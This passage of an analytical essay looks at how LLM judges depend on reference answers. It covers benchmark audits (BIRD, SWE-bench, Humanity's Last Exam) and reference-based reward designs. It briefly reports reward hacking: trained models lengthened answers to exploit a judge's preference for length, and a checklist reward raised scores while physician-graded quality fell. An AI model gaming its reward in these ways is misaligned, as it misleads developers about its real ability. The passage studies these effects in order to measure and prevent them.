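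For the good references, correctness mattered much more than human authorship. When people checked GPT-4o's answers and kept only the correct ones as references, most of the difference from human-written references disappeared. This suggests that How2Everything's use of GPT-4.1 to write references is not a problem in itself, but How2Everything lacks a comparable human check.

### Judges that write their own references

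If a developer has no trustworthy reference, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues also tested this. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.48 without a reference, 0.52 with its own and 0.68 with a human one. Qwen2.5 7B, a much weaker model, reached 0.63 with human references, which was higher than GPT-4o's kappa with its own.

Self-written references fail on questions the judge itself gets wrong, which the average does not show. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa was 0.16 without a reference, 0.13 with its own, and 0.81 with a human reference. These figures come from a small subset and are uncertain by about 0.14 either way, but the gap between the human reference and the other two conditions is far larger than that. Judges also tend to grade their own answers too generously, and self-written references made this bias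 worse.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to the method in *Do Before You Judge*. They tested eleven judges on 21 tasks and measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at grading an answer to the same question. After controlling for whether the graded answer was correct, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons. When judges used their own answers as references, it rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 comparisons.

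A higher correlation makes it easier to choose a judge, since the model that answers best will also tend to grade best, but it doesn't mean that the grades are better. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, self-written references beat ordinary reasoning only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ between datasets, and they warn that a judge may penalize a correct answer because its own reference is wrong.

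A reference that the judge writes itself can't conflict with the judge's belief at the time of writing, so this setup resembles the version of Lee's experiment in which the gap disappeared. The judge will seem reliable because it follows its reference, even when both are wrong. A mined reference at least comes from outside the model, so it can contain facts that the judge lacks.

### Extra facts and extra references

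Real references are often incomplete rather than false. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 26 answers that were marked wrong against a dataset's references but that human annotators considered right. On a scale where 1 is best, judges with only those references gave these answers average scores between 0.291 and 0.339, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them between 0.645 and 0.780. In a set of 624 answers, grading by reference wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed only 5. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was weaker evidence that it was wrong.

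Retrieved facts are not a general substitute for a sound reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about perovskite solar cells with computable answers. Without the answer key, a leading model still rejected about 33% of correct answers when given passages from the scientific literature. The passages helped smaller judges more, raising Qwen3 8B's agreement with the computed answers from 49.2% to 70.5%, but its kappa was still only 0.248. For procedures, retrieval should help most when a page states the disputed fact, such as how to thaw a turkey, and less when the judge must work out whether ten steps fit together.

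Using several references might also protect against one bad one. In tests by Shi and colleagues, average judging accuracy rose from 81.4% with a single reference to 82.3% with a vote over five. Strong models wrote these references, so the vote had few gross errors to correct, and the gain could be larger with web references. But voting would not help if all five web pages repeated the same wrong advice about thawing on the counter.

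Shi and colleagues also found that giving judges a reference raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is an improvement when the reference is good, but judges that follow a bad reference would also agree more often on its errors.

### From short answers to ten steps

Short-answer experiments are good evidence that judges can follow a false reference and that their beliefs affect whether they do, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens with procedures. When the only answer in a reference is wrong, the judge has nothing correct to compare a response with, whereas nine of the ten steps in the turkey recipe still provide useful information.

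Suppose there are 100 candidates for the turkey. Forty are sound and thaw it in the refrigerator. Fifty have serious faults in other steps, which the reference exposes. The other ten are sound except that they thaw the turkey on the counter, as the reference does. A judge that treats any other thawing method as a critical failure will fail the 40 sound candidates, pass the ten that use the counter and correctly fail the other 50. Its J is about −0.17, which is bad but far from the −1 of a complete inversion. If the judge instead accepts the refrigerator as a harmless variation, the 40 pass as well and J rises to about 0.83. The harm done by a wrong step in the reference therefore depends on whether the judge considers a difference from it critical. Short answers can't test this, because an answer like Shere Khan can't be a harmless variation of Bing Russell.

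Other differences make procedures riskier. A wrong step among nine sensible ones looks more credible than an actor in *The Jungle Book*, so judges may override it less often. Under How2Score, one critical failure fails a candidate, so a false objection to one step can fail it even if the judge compares the other nine correctly. When the reference omits a step, there is no false statement for the judge to recognize.

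A direct test would start with reference procedures that experts had checked. Researchers could change or delete one step in each reference, keep the candidates the same, and have experts grade the candidates without seeing any reference. They should report false passes and false fails separately, because an average such as GPT-4o's 49.8% can reveal little about how a judge is grading.

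## Audits: how often published references are wrong

How closely a judge should follow its references depends on how many of them are wrong. For How2Bench, the only estimate comes from GPT-4.1, which helped write the references. In other fields, people who checked the stored solutions found flaws in under 1% to over 60% of items. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted as a flaw and how they picked the items.

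### Gold queries

SQL is the standard language for retrieving information from a database. In a text-to-SQL test, a model receives a question in English and writes a query to answer it. A program then runs both the model's query and the test makers' own query, called the gold query, and compares the results. A query is more like a procedure than a one-word answer is, because it is a short chain of operations, such as joining two tables, keeping some of the rows, sorting them and taking the first.

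*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audited two widely used tests, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The gold query sorts the state special schools by a column named "Enrollment (K-12)", which includes kindergarten, and returns the top one. Suppose one school has 60 children in kindergarten and 400 in the higher grades, and another has 10 and 430. The second school is the right answer, but the gold query returns the first because 460 is more than 440, so a model that writes a correct query is marked wrong.

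The question also comes with a note, "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", so a model that follows the note will pass. The mistake is in both the question and the answer key, much as a bad recipe in How2Everything can put milk on the resource list.

Jin and colleagues first used an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model to test each gold query. The agent ran small queries on the database, then wrote a report. Two of the four researchers independently checked every example the agent flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. They then looked for the same faults in other questions about the same databases. They counted an example as wrong if the question had several reasonable meanings, or if the query didn't match the question, misused the data or relied on a false belief about the subject.

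BIRD Mini-Dev, the smaller set they audited, has 498 distinct examples. The agent flagged 274, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228 of those. Their final count was 263 examples with errors, or 52.8%. SQL experts from a team called Arcwise had already reported 161 of these, or 32.3% of the set. Both teams examined the same set, so the other 102 came from a closer search or a broader definition of error. More may remain, because the agent missed 23 of Arcwise's 161 and the researchers didn't systematically review everything it passed.

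However, the 52.8% of examples that were flawed include some with a defensible gold query. The question was ambiguous in 78 of the 263 flawed examples, so at least 185, or 37% of the set, had some other fault.

A faulty query can also return the right result by luck. One gold query in the full BIRD development set is meant to find the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix, but it sorts lap times as text, so it would rank an 11-minute lap as faster than a 2-minute one. The mistake didn't affect the result until the auditors added an 11-minute lap to the data.

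Only 121 of the 547 gold queries for Spider 2.0-Snow were public, and Jin and colleagues found faults in 76 of those (62.8%). A separate paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, reports 66.1% for the same test. Both rates are surprisingly high, given that the makers of Spider 2.0 had already corrected 45% of their examples in one round of checks and 5% in another. They updated the gold queries again in October 2025, but the audit used a version from before that update.

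### A corrected leaderboard

To measure how the errors affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534. They corrected 48 of them, changing 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 background notes. Then they reran 16 text-to-SQL agents from BIRD's leaderboard.

Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected examples and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which took it from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. Agents moved five places on average. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.32, too low to rule out chance with 16 agents.

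The sample doesn't seem to be the problem, because the ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set. But each example is worth one percentage point, so small changes in rank mean little.

Two of the questions show how a shared mistake can distort a ranking. Their gold queries lacked the keyword DISTINCT and so counted repeated entries more than once. CHESS failed both questions until the researchers corrected the gold queries. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake as the annotators and passed both until the correction.

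The formula for scores may explain why the order changed so much. When 48% of references are bad, a model that trails another on sound references can overtake it if its pass rate on bad ones is higher by more than about 1.1 times that gap. If 10% were bad, its lead on them would have to be more than nine times the gap.

Correcting the gold queries alone produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking after all the corrections. An audit of a mined procedure would likewise need to cover the goal and the resource list as well as the steps.

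### Patches that work and tests that don't

A reference can run without errors and still lead to wrong grades. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix bugs in open-source software. Each problem comes from a real report, and its reference, called the gold patch, is the change the developers made in response. A model's patch doesn't have to resemble the gold patch, but it must pass the tests the developers wrote for their change. Those tests sometimes require details that aren't in the report.

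SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that passed a review of 1,699, in which three experts checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, the ones that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

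In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation. The problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the gold patch fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one of them. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

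The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500 if the unaudited ones are sound. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the leading score at the time was 80.9%. So the last few points of progress on this test may have been a poor measure of programming ability.

OpenAI published no corrected scores and stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the problem description doesn't specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled details from the software's release notes in its reasoning. Here a model's pass rate on bad references rose because it had learned what the tests required.

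OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of all public tasks. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200, or 27.4%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, again without publishing corrected scores.

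Broken tasks can cause false passes as well as false fails. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks, or about 587 tasks. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. This is probably partly because some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of all the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often.

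### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its references are mostly short answers, but many come with a written step-by-step solution, called a rationale.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully.

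In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to find cases where their answers strongly conflicted with the official one. The researchers' own experts then made the final decisions and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the fixable questions, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were still uncertain.

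The 1,832 questions that did not pass unchanged made up 73% of the exam, but about half of their official answers were valid. Some revised questions had faults only in the notation or the rationale, and some uncertain ones needed a specialist whom the team didn't have. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, 36.8% of the official answers were wrong. In engineering and the humanities, most were uncertain.

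The rationales were worse than the answers, with more invalid than valid in the same group. This is the closest the exam comes to evidence about stored procedures, and it suggests that a correct result doesn't guarantee correct steps. Zhai and colleagues report missing information as the most common fault in the mathematics and biology rationales. However, their list of faults gives the same number to steps that contradict known facts, so it isn't clear which fault they mean.

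They then tested models on the original and corrected versions. The right-hand columns cover only the items whose question or answer they had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
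| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained about 8 to 11 points overall, but the order stayed essentially the same, which is very different from BIRD. No model had done well on the flawed questions, so none had gained a large advantage from them, and most of the models were already several points apart. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

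Some of the gain may come from how the researchers made the corrections. They used models to help check the questions and suggest repairs, so the process may have favoured versions that models can answer. Some of the researchers also work on Qwen, one of the model families they tested.

Experts can also disagree with a correction. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a stronger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question was how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two runs use the hardware in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer who measured the rate might well get the original answer.

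The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released a cleaned version of 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable with scores on the full exam because the mix of questions is different. We therefore can't use the difference between the two scores to estimate how much the errors affected results.

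### Why auditing failures inflates the error rate

Auditors often start with the items that models fail, because bad references are easier to find there. But this makes the error rate look higher than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong, and a model passes 80% of the items with sound references and 5% of those with wrong ones. It will fail 190 items with sound references and about 48 with wrong ones. Auditors who review only these failures will find that 20% of the references are wrong, four times the true rate of 5%.

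OpenAI chose its 138 SWE-bench problems this way, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. HLE has the same bias, because its makers built it from questions that leading models failed, and a wrong official answer makes a question very hard to pass. Ríos considers this selection the likely cause of the high error rate, which is a good reason not to expect the same rate in references not chosen for difficulty.

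*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys among 73 questions. The other rechecked questions were sound but difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see. Failure by many models is therefore a reason to check the reference, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong.

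An audit of failures also misses errors that let models pass, such as a mistake in the reference that the models share or a test that checks too little. The two main faults found in the SWE-bench Verified audit both made tests too demanding, while tests that check too little would mostly be among the problems that o3 solved. So the audit probably overstates the general error rate and understates the share of errors that cause false passes.

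Sampling without regard to models' answers avoids both problems. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading information, reports a check of 150 items chosen this way. Each item was reviewed twice, and one flaw was confirmed, a rate of 0.67%. But the reviewers assumed that the source facts were correct and checked only whether each text followed the intended design, so an item with a wrong source could still pass. The low rate is evidence that the items were carefully constructed, but it doesn't show that the answers are true.

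How2Mine doesn't select goals that models fail, so it lacks the bias that such selection introduces in HLE. Its filter should lower the error rate, but the remaining errors will tend to be ones that GPT-4.1 accepts. Other models may accept them too, so reviewing failed candidates would be a poor way to find them.

### Which errors a procedure can share

The faults in these audits fall into five types, and procedures can have all of them.

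| Type of error | Example from an audit | Example in a procedure | Likely effect on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Using K-12 enrolment for grades 1 to 12 | Thawing a turkey on the counter | False passes and false fails |
| Incomplete | Counting repeated entries because DISTINCT is missing | Servicing a turnstile without restoring the power | False passes |
| One of several valid answers | Requiring the name get_annotation | Requiring vinegar when citric acid also works | False fails |
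| Outdated | A question that later theory has made invalid | Paying last year's filing fee | False fails for current advice |
| Ill-posed goal | Asking about the French Grand Prix without naming a year | Selling a share of an apartment without naming a country | Either |

An incomplete gold query also causes false fails, because a complete query returns a different result. A judge that grades procedures, however, can accept a candidate that adds the missing step.

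How2Mine's category of unreasonable procedures covers only the first two types, and only when the fault is serious enough to make the goal implausible. GPT-4.1's rewording of goals should reduce the third type. No step checks a page's age, and the final question, whether there is largely one way to proceed, only partly covers ill-posed goals.

Some of the faults found in these audits don't apply well to procedures. Garbled notation was the main fault in the wording of HLE's computer science questions, but most household instructions contain little notation. Steps in the wrong order are a common fault in procedures, one the query audits didn't have to cover because SQL itself fixes the order in which the parts of a query take effect. A web page can easily list oiling a casing before painting it.

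These audits concern queries, code and exam answers, so their error rates can't be applied directly to how-to references. For procedures, the nearest human evidence is the StepBench check, in which people rejected GPT-4.1's editing in 37 of 200 cases. Household tasks are easier to check than HLE questions, which is a reason to expect fewer errors. But BIRD went through double-blind annotation and expert review, and How2Bench's references have had no comparable human check. A true error rate well above the 3.4% that GPT-4.1 rejected would not be surprising.

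A fairly small audit could settle this. If experts checked 300 references drawn at random and found 10% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. The experts would need to use reliable sources on each subject, because comparing a reference with its original web page would show only whether GPT-4.1 had copied the page correctly.

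## Training models with reference procedures as the reward

The training references in How2Everything came from the same pipeline as the test references, so they probably contain errors at a similar, unknown rate. Models trained on them still gained more than 10 points on How2Bench, though that gain may come partly from better procedures and partly from closer agreement with the references. Other researchers have built stricter and looser rewards from references, and how much damage one wrong step in a reference can do depends on the design of the reward.

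### The How2Everything runs

Chang and colleagues drew 100,000 goals for training, balanced across the 14 topics. They compared each test item with its nearest neighbour in the training set and dropped it if the two were too similar. Then they trained Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Think with GRPO for 1,000 steps.

The reward is worth up to three points, one each for the judge's verdict, the format and the length. The length reward falls steeply outside its 20% margin, so a candidate that is 34% too long gets 0.42 and one that is 53% too long gets 0.13. The second candidate loses 0.87 of a point, so the extra length would increase its expected reward only if it raised the chance of passing the judge by more than 87 percentage points.

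How2Judge supplied the reward, so the models might simply have learned to get high scores from that judge. To test this, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same procedures.

| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 → 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 → 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 → 24.8 (+9.2) |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 → 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 → 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 → 28.1 (+8.0) |
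| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.3 → 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 → 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 → 20.3 (+6.8) |

The gains were smaller in five of the six comparisons with outside judges, but at least 64% of each gain remained. Gemini is a better check than GPT-5, because How2Judge was trained on GPT-5's verdicts and may share its biases.

The researchers also ran twelve standard tests of knowledge, chat, mathematics, code and logic to check whether the training had harmed other abilities. Of the 36 scores, 19 rose, 15 fell and 2 stayed the same. Each model's average change was between +0.1 and +1.1 points. The largest fall was 2.8 points, for Qwen3 4B on a mathematics test, and the largest rise was 5.4 points, for Olmo on a mathematics competition. This is good evidence that the training did little harm, but none of the tests measures whether the models' instructions work.

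### General habits or particular facts

Two further experiments give some idea of what the models learned. In the first, Chang and colleagues applied the same training recipe to snapshots of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to a snapshot taken 10% of the way through and 20.3 points to the final one. The early snapshot could also have learned a list format, so the final snapshot's larger gain probably depended on knowledge it already had.

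In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3 8B on procedures from a single topic. Training on science, mathematics and technology alone raised its overall score by 9.4 points, almost as much as training on all 14 topics, and its score on crime and law by 14.9 points. Science procedures contain little about law, so the model must have learned something general, such as stating exact settings or including every prerequisite. Training only on food and dining helped less, adding 5.6 points overall and 1.9 on science.

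This was meant to test whether the models were learning only a format, which should carry over to every topic. By that standard, the science run supports the format explanation and the food run counts against it.

The science run is mildly reassuring about bad references. If most of the gain comes from general habits, the models probably learned few individual facts from the references, and so few individual mistakes. But they could have learned bad habits that many references share. For example, GPT-4.1 tends to delete warnings when it rewrites a procedure, so a model trained on science procedures could learn to leave warnings out of legal ones.

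### Why copying the references did not help

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the references, is a simpler way to use them and needs no judge. Chang and colleagues tried it on six models. Three had received only general training, and their scores changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. The other three already followed instructions, and all three scored lower afterward. Olmo 3 7B Instruct fell from 30.2 to 22.1.

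The researchers' explanation is that imitation makes one particular text more probable, whereas the judge accepts any procedure without a critical failure. A model that would already have written correct instructions for descaling a kettle gains nothing by learning the reference's wording, and it may lose some of its existing ability.

Length may also explain much of the fall. Olmo's answers shrank from an average of 102 tokens to 74, and shorter answers tend to score lower. Based on the relationship between length and score that the researchers measured for this model, this reduction would lower its score from 30.2 to about 23.7, which is most of the drop. This is only a rough estimate, because the same calculation predicts a larger fall for Qwen3 8B than occurred. The calculation also can't show whether the shorter answers lost useful details or only padding.

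### What happened without the length reward

In preliminary runs, Chang and colleagues left out the length reward.

| Model | Length reward | How2Bench score | Length compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 43.5 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 54.4 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 48.6 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 67.0 | 1.53 |

Without it, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one point of GPT-5's 68.0. Its procedures are unlikely to have become almost as good as GPT-5's, and the researchers treat the extra gain as a sign that the model was exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

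The scores fit that explanation well. The earlier estimate of how length affects the odds of passing predicts that the longer answers from the runs with the length reward would score about 55.7 for Qwen3 4B and 67.6 for Qwen3 8B. They actually scored 54.4 and 67.0.

So the judge's grade depends strongly on length, and a model can learn to exploit this within 1,000 training steps. The experiment doesn't show that the extra words were useless. The number of steps in each procedure was fixed, so the model could only lengthen its answers by writing longer steps, and some of the added text may have been temperatures, quantities or waiting times. Human or outside grades would have helped settle the question, but the paper reports none for these answers.

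The length reward limits the problem but doesn't correct the judge. It uses the reference's length as the standard, which is sensible when the reference has about the right amount of detail. If the source web page was too brief, the model must also be too brief or lose part of its reward.

### Better procedures or closer conformity

How2Judge, GPT-5 and Gemini all graded the trained models against the same references. If a model had learned to repeat errors common in those references, all three would have recorded an improvement.

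Wrong references can't account for the whole gain unless they are very common. Even if 10% of references were wrong, a model would have to go from failing all of them to passing all of them to gain 10 points, which is unlikely. Most of the improvement therefore probably came on goals with sound references. But even on those goals, a model can gain by learning to choose the method a web tutorial would use when several would work, because a judge that is too strict about alternatives will pass that method more often.

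In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions with a reward that added up points for each item on a checklist. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model's score under the usual criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score under separate criteria, which physicians had written and training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge, which had played no part in the training, graded both, so changing the judge without changing the criteria would not have exposed the decline.

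The paper attributes much of the decline to adding up the scores for separate criteria. A model could omit crucial advice, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the points with easy extras. When the researchers required whole groups of the same criteria to be met together, they recovered about a third of the loss. How2Everything is less prone to this problem because a procedure with a single critical failure loses the judge's entire point. A procedure for selling an apartment can't make up for a missing 30-day wait by adding helpful advice. Like any other procedure, however, it can still earn the two points for format and length.

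How2Everything has no equivalent of the physicians' criteria. Experts could provide one by grading procedures from before and after training without seeing any reference.

### A stricter reward for laboratory protocols

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed rules instead of the judge during reinforcement learning, because the judge would have cost too much. The rules make up a reward called SCORE, which compares a model's laboratory protocol with a reference.

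The references come from SciRecipe, a dataset built from about 12,000 published protocols in 27 areas of biology. The sources, which include *Nature Protocols*, are better than the average web tutorial. But Grok 4 restructured the protocols, sometimes changing the order of their steps, and GPT-5 Chat turned them into questions and answers. Another model reviewed the results, and doctoral students inspected them.

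The model must write each protocol twice, first as a structured outline and then in ordinary sentences. Each step of the outline has one action, the objects it acts on and its parameters, such as "incubate", "cells" and "10 minutes". The prompt also supplies a list of permitted actions. The reward is a product:

SCORE = format gate × consistency gate × step-count term × meaning term

The two gates are each scored 1 or 0. The first requires the protocol to have all its sections in the right form. The second requires each written step to contain at least 95% of the terms in the matching outline step. If either gate is 0, the whole reward is 0.

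The step-count term depends on d, the difference between the number of steps in the candidate and the reference:

step-count term = cos(πd / 2M) if d < M, and otherwise 0

M is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down but never less than 1. A second rule penalizes wordy steps. As printed, it divides the term by the average number of words per step when that average exceeds 30, so raising the average from 30 words to 31 would cut the reward by 97%.

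The meaning term has two parts:

meaning term = order + average of m × (object overlap + ½ × parameter overlap)

The average covers only steps whose actions match, and m falls as a step moves away from its position in the reference. Order is 1 if the two lists of actions are identical or if deleting actions from one gives the other, and 0 otherwise. Sun and colleagues give the example of a reference with four steps: harvest the cells, break them open, spin them in a centrifuge and measure the result. A candidate that skips the centrifuge still gets 1 for order, but one that uses the centrifuge before breaking the cells open gets 0.

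They argue that a protocol with its steps in the wrong order is invalid, however similar its text is to the reference. Their formula is less strict, because the meaning term can reach 2.5 and a wrong order lowers the score by only 1.

The trained model, Thoth, started from Qwen3 8B and learned from protocol texts and examples before reinforcement learning. It averaged 52.1 over nine measures, compared with 48.4 for ChatGPT-4o and 34.3 for the original Qwen3 8B. Reinforcement learning added about 11 points on the five measures that the researchers call executability. Nobody executed the protocols; these measures compare the candidate's steps with the reference's, and they closely follow the terms of the reward. For example, Thoth matched the reference's exact number of steps 53% of the time, but only 10% when the researchers removed the step-count difference from the reward.

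GPT-5 averaged 32.8, below the untrained Qwen3 8B. It probably scored lower because it wrote longer or differently organized protocols, not because it knew less about laboratory work than a small general model. It matched the reference's number of steps only 19% of the time.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. The question asks how to fix and stain spheroids, which are small balls of cells, for microscopy. The reference has four steps, none of which is staining: wash the spheroids, remove the liquid, soak them in a fixative and wash them again. Grok 4 gave 13 steps, including antibodies and a DNA stain, and Sun and colleagues criticize it for overthinking. The reference appears to answer only half the question, although the spheroids may already have had a fluorescent label, and 13 steps may well be too many. Under SCORE, a candidate with one more step than the reference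 would keep about 71% of the step-count term, and a candidate with two more would score zero overall.

SCORE has no judge that could detect such an omission. It also reuses its references far more than How2Everything does. Thoth's reinforcement learning made 15 passes through about 10,200 questions, so a faulty reference could affect the model on every pass, whereas most of How2Everything's training goals never came up.

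### A looser reward for partial progress

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used references to train a model on mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nearly all attempts earn zero, so GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from.

They solved this by giving partial credit. The model sees only the problem, while a judge also sees a written solution and rates the model's attempt from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to lead to that solution. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns the rating into a reward between 0 and 1. In one version the judge rates the complete attempt, and in another it rates the attempt after each section, so the model earns credit for the sections that bring it closer to the solution.

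The researchers used this reward only for the first 230 steps, then switched to ordinary training in which only the final answer counts. They argue that rewards in the first stage needn't be perfectly accurate as long as they encourage a wide range of useful approaches.

After both stages, the version with section-by-section credit solved 63.4% of problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 58.8% for the version trained on final answers in both stages. Imitating the written solutions did badly here too, lowering the model's first-stage score on AIME 2025 from 46.5% to 6.0%. The second stage raised it only to 26.6%.

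The researchers also tested how much the judge relied on having the right reference. They gave it the same attempts with the correct solution, no solution, or a solution to a different problem. The table shows the average of the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as a pass.

| Reference | Mathematics | Open-ended science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
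| None | 39.2% | 25.2% | 8.2% |
| From another problem | 50.4% | 36.7% | 10.0% |

J measures how well a grader separates sound answers from unsound ones. In mathematics, it was about 0.64 when the grader had the correct solution, 0.22 when it had none and almost exactly 0 when it had a wrong one. The wrong solutions weren't even plausible, since they answered different questions. In coding, the reference made hardly any difference, apparently because the grader could trace what the program did. Procedures are probably closer to mathematics, since a grader can't trace a property sale the way it can trace a program.

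ExpRL still limits how far a solution can depart from the reference. Under the prompt for rating sections, the judge must treat the reference as ground truth and credit a different approach only if it supports the same necessary intermediate claims. A valid solution that differs from the reference may therefore receive little reward. The model has more freedom than in How2Everything mainly because it isn't given a resource list, step count or target length, and because it can receive partial reward.

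### One wrong step in each design

The turkey recipe from the judge experiments shows how these designs differ. Its reference has ten steps, and the second wrongly thaws the turkey on the counter overnight. Suppose one candidate is identical to the reference and another differs only in thawing the turkey in the refrigerator. The designs are listed from strictest to loosest. The ExpRL figures assume that its judge would take off one rating point for the difference.

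| Design | What the model must match | Reward for refrigerator | Reward for counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The reference's exact words | None; the model copies the counter step | None; the model copies the counter step |
| SCORE | Actions, order, objects, parameters and step count | 2.45 out of 2.5, or 1.5 if the action differs | 2.5 |
| How2Everything | Step count, length and whatever the judge considers critical | 2 or 3 out of 3 | 3 |
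| ExpRL | Progress towards the reference solution | Perhaps 0.75 out of 1 | 1 |

A stricter design doesn't always do more harm. In SCORE, the place and time of thawing are parameters of one step in ten, so the candidate that thaws in the refrigerator loses only 2% of its reward if its step and the reference's both use the action "thaw". In How2Everything, the same candidate loses a third of its reward if the judge considers the difference critical, and nothing if the judge accepts it.

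SCORE penalizes differences in actions much more heavily. If the reference has "leave" where the candidate has "refrigerate", you can't get either list of actions by deleting items from the other, so the order part falls to zero and the candidate loses 40%. A reference with its steps in the wrong order would have a similar effect. For example, the turnstile reference puts oiling the casing before painting it, so a candidate that sensibly put painting first would lose about 40%.

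GRPO can also magnify a small loss of reward. Thoth's training used five rollouts per question. If four used the refrigerator and one used the counter, but they were otherwise identical, the counter rollout would have an advantage of +2 and the others −0.5, even though their rewards differ by only 0.05. In practice, the rollouts would also differ in other ways, which would usually matter more.

Imitation is the riskiest design when the model's own procedures are already better than the reference. It can teach a step that the model would never have written, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce steps that appear in the rollouts. If the reference wrongly uses the counter and all eight How2Everything rollouts use the refrigerator, the judge may fail them all, but those failures don't train the model to use the counter.

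In ExpRL, the second stage could correct some of the first stage's mistakes, because an approach that led to wrong answers would stop earning rewards. This requires a correct final answer to check against. A turkey recipe doesn't have one, so a developer who used ExpRL for procedures would need another independent check, such as expert grades, for the second stage.

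## Experiments that train models on wrong references

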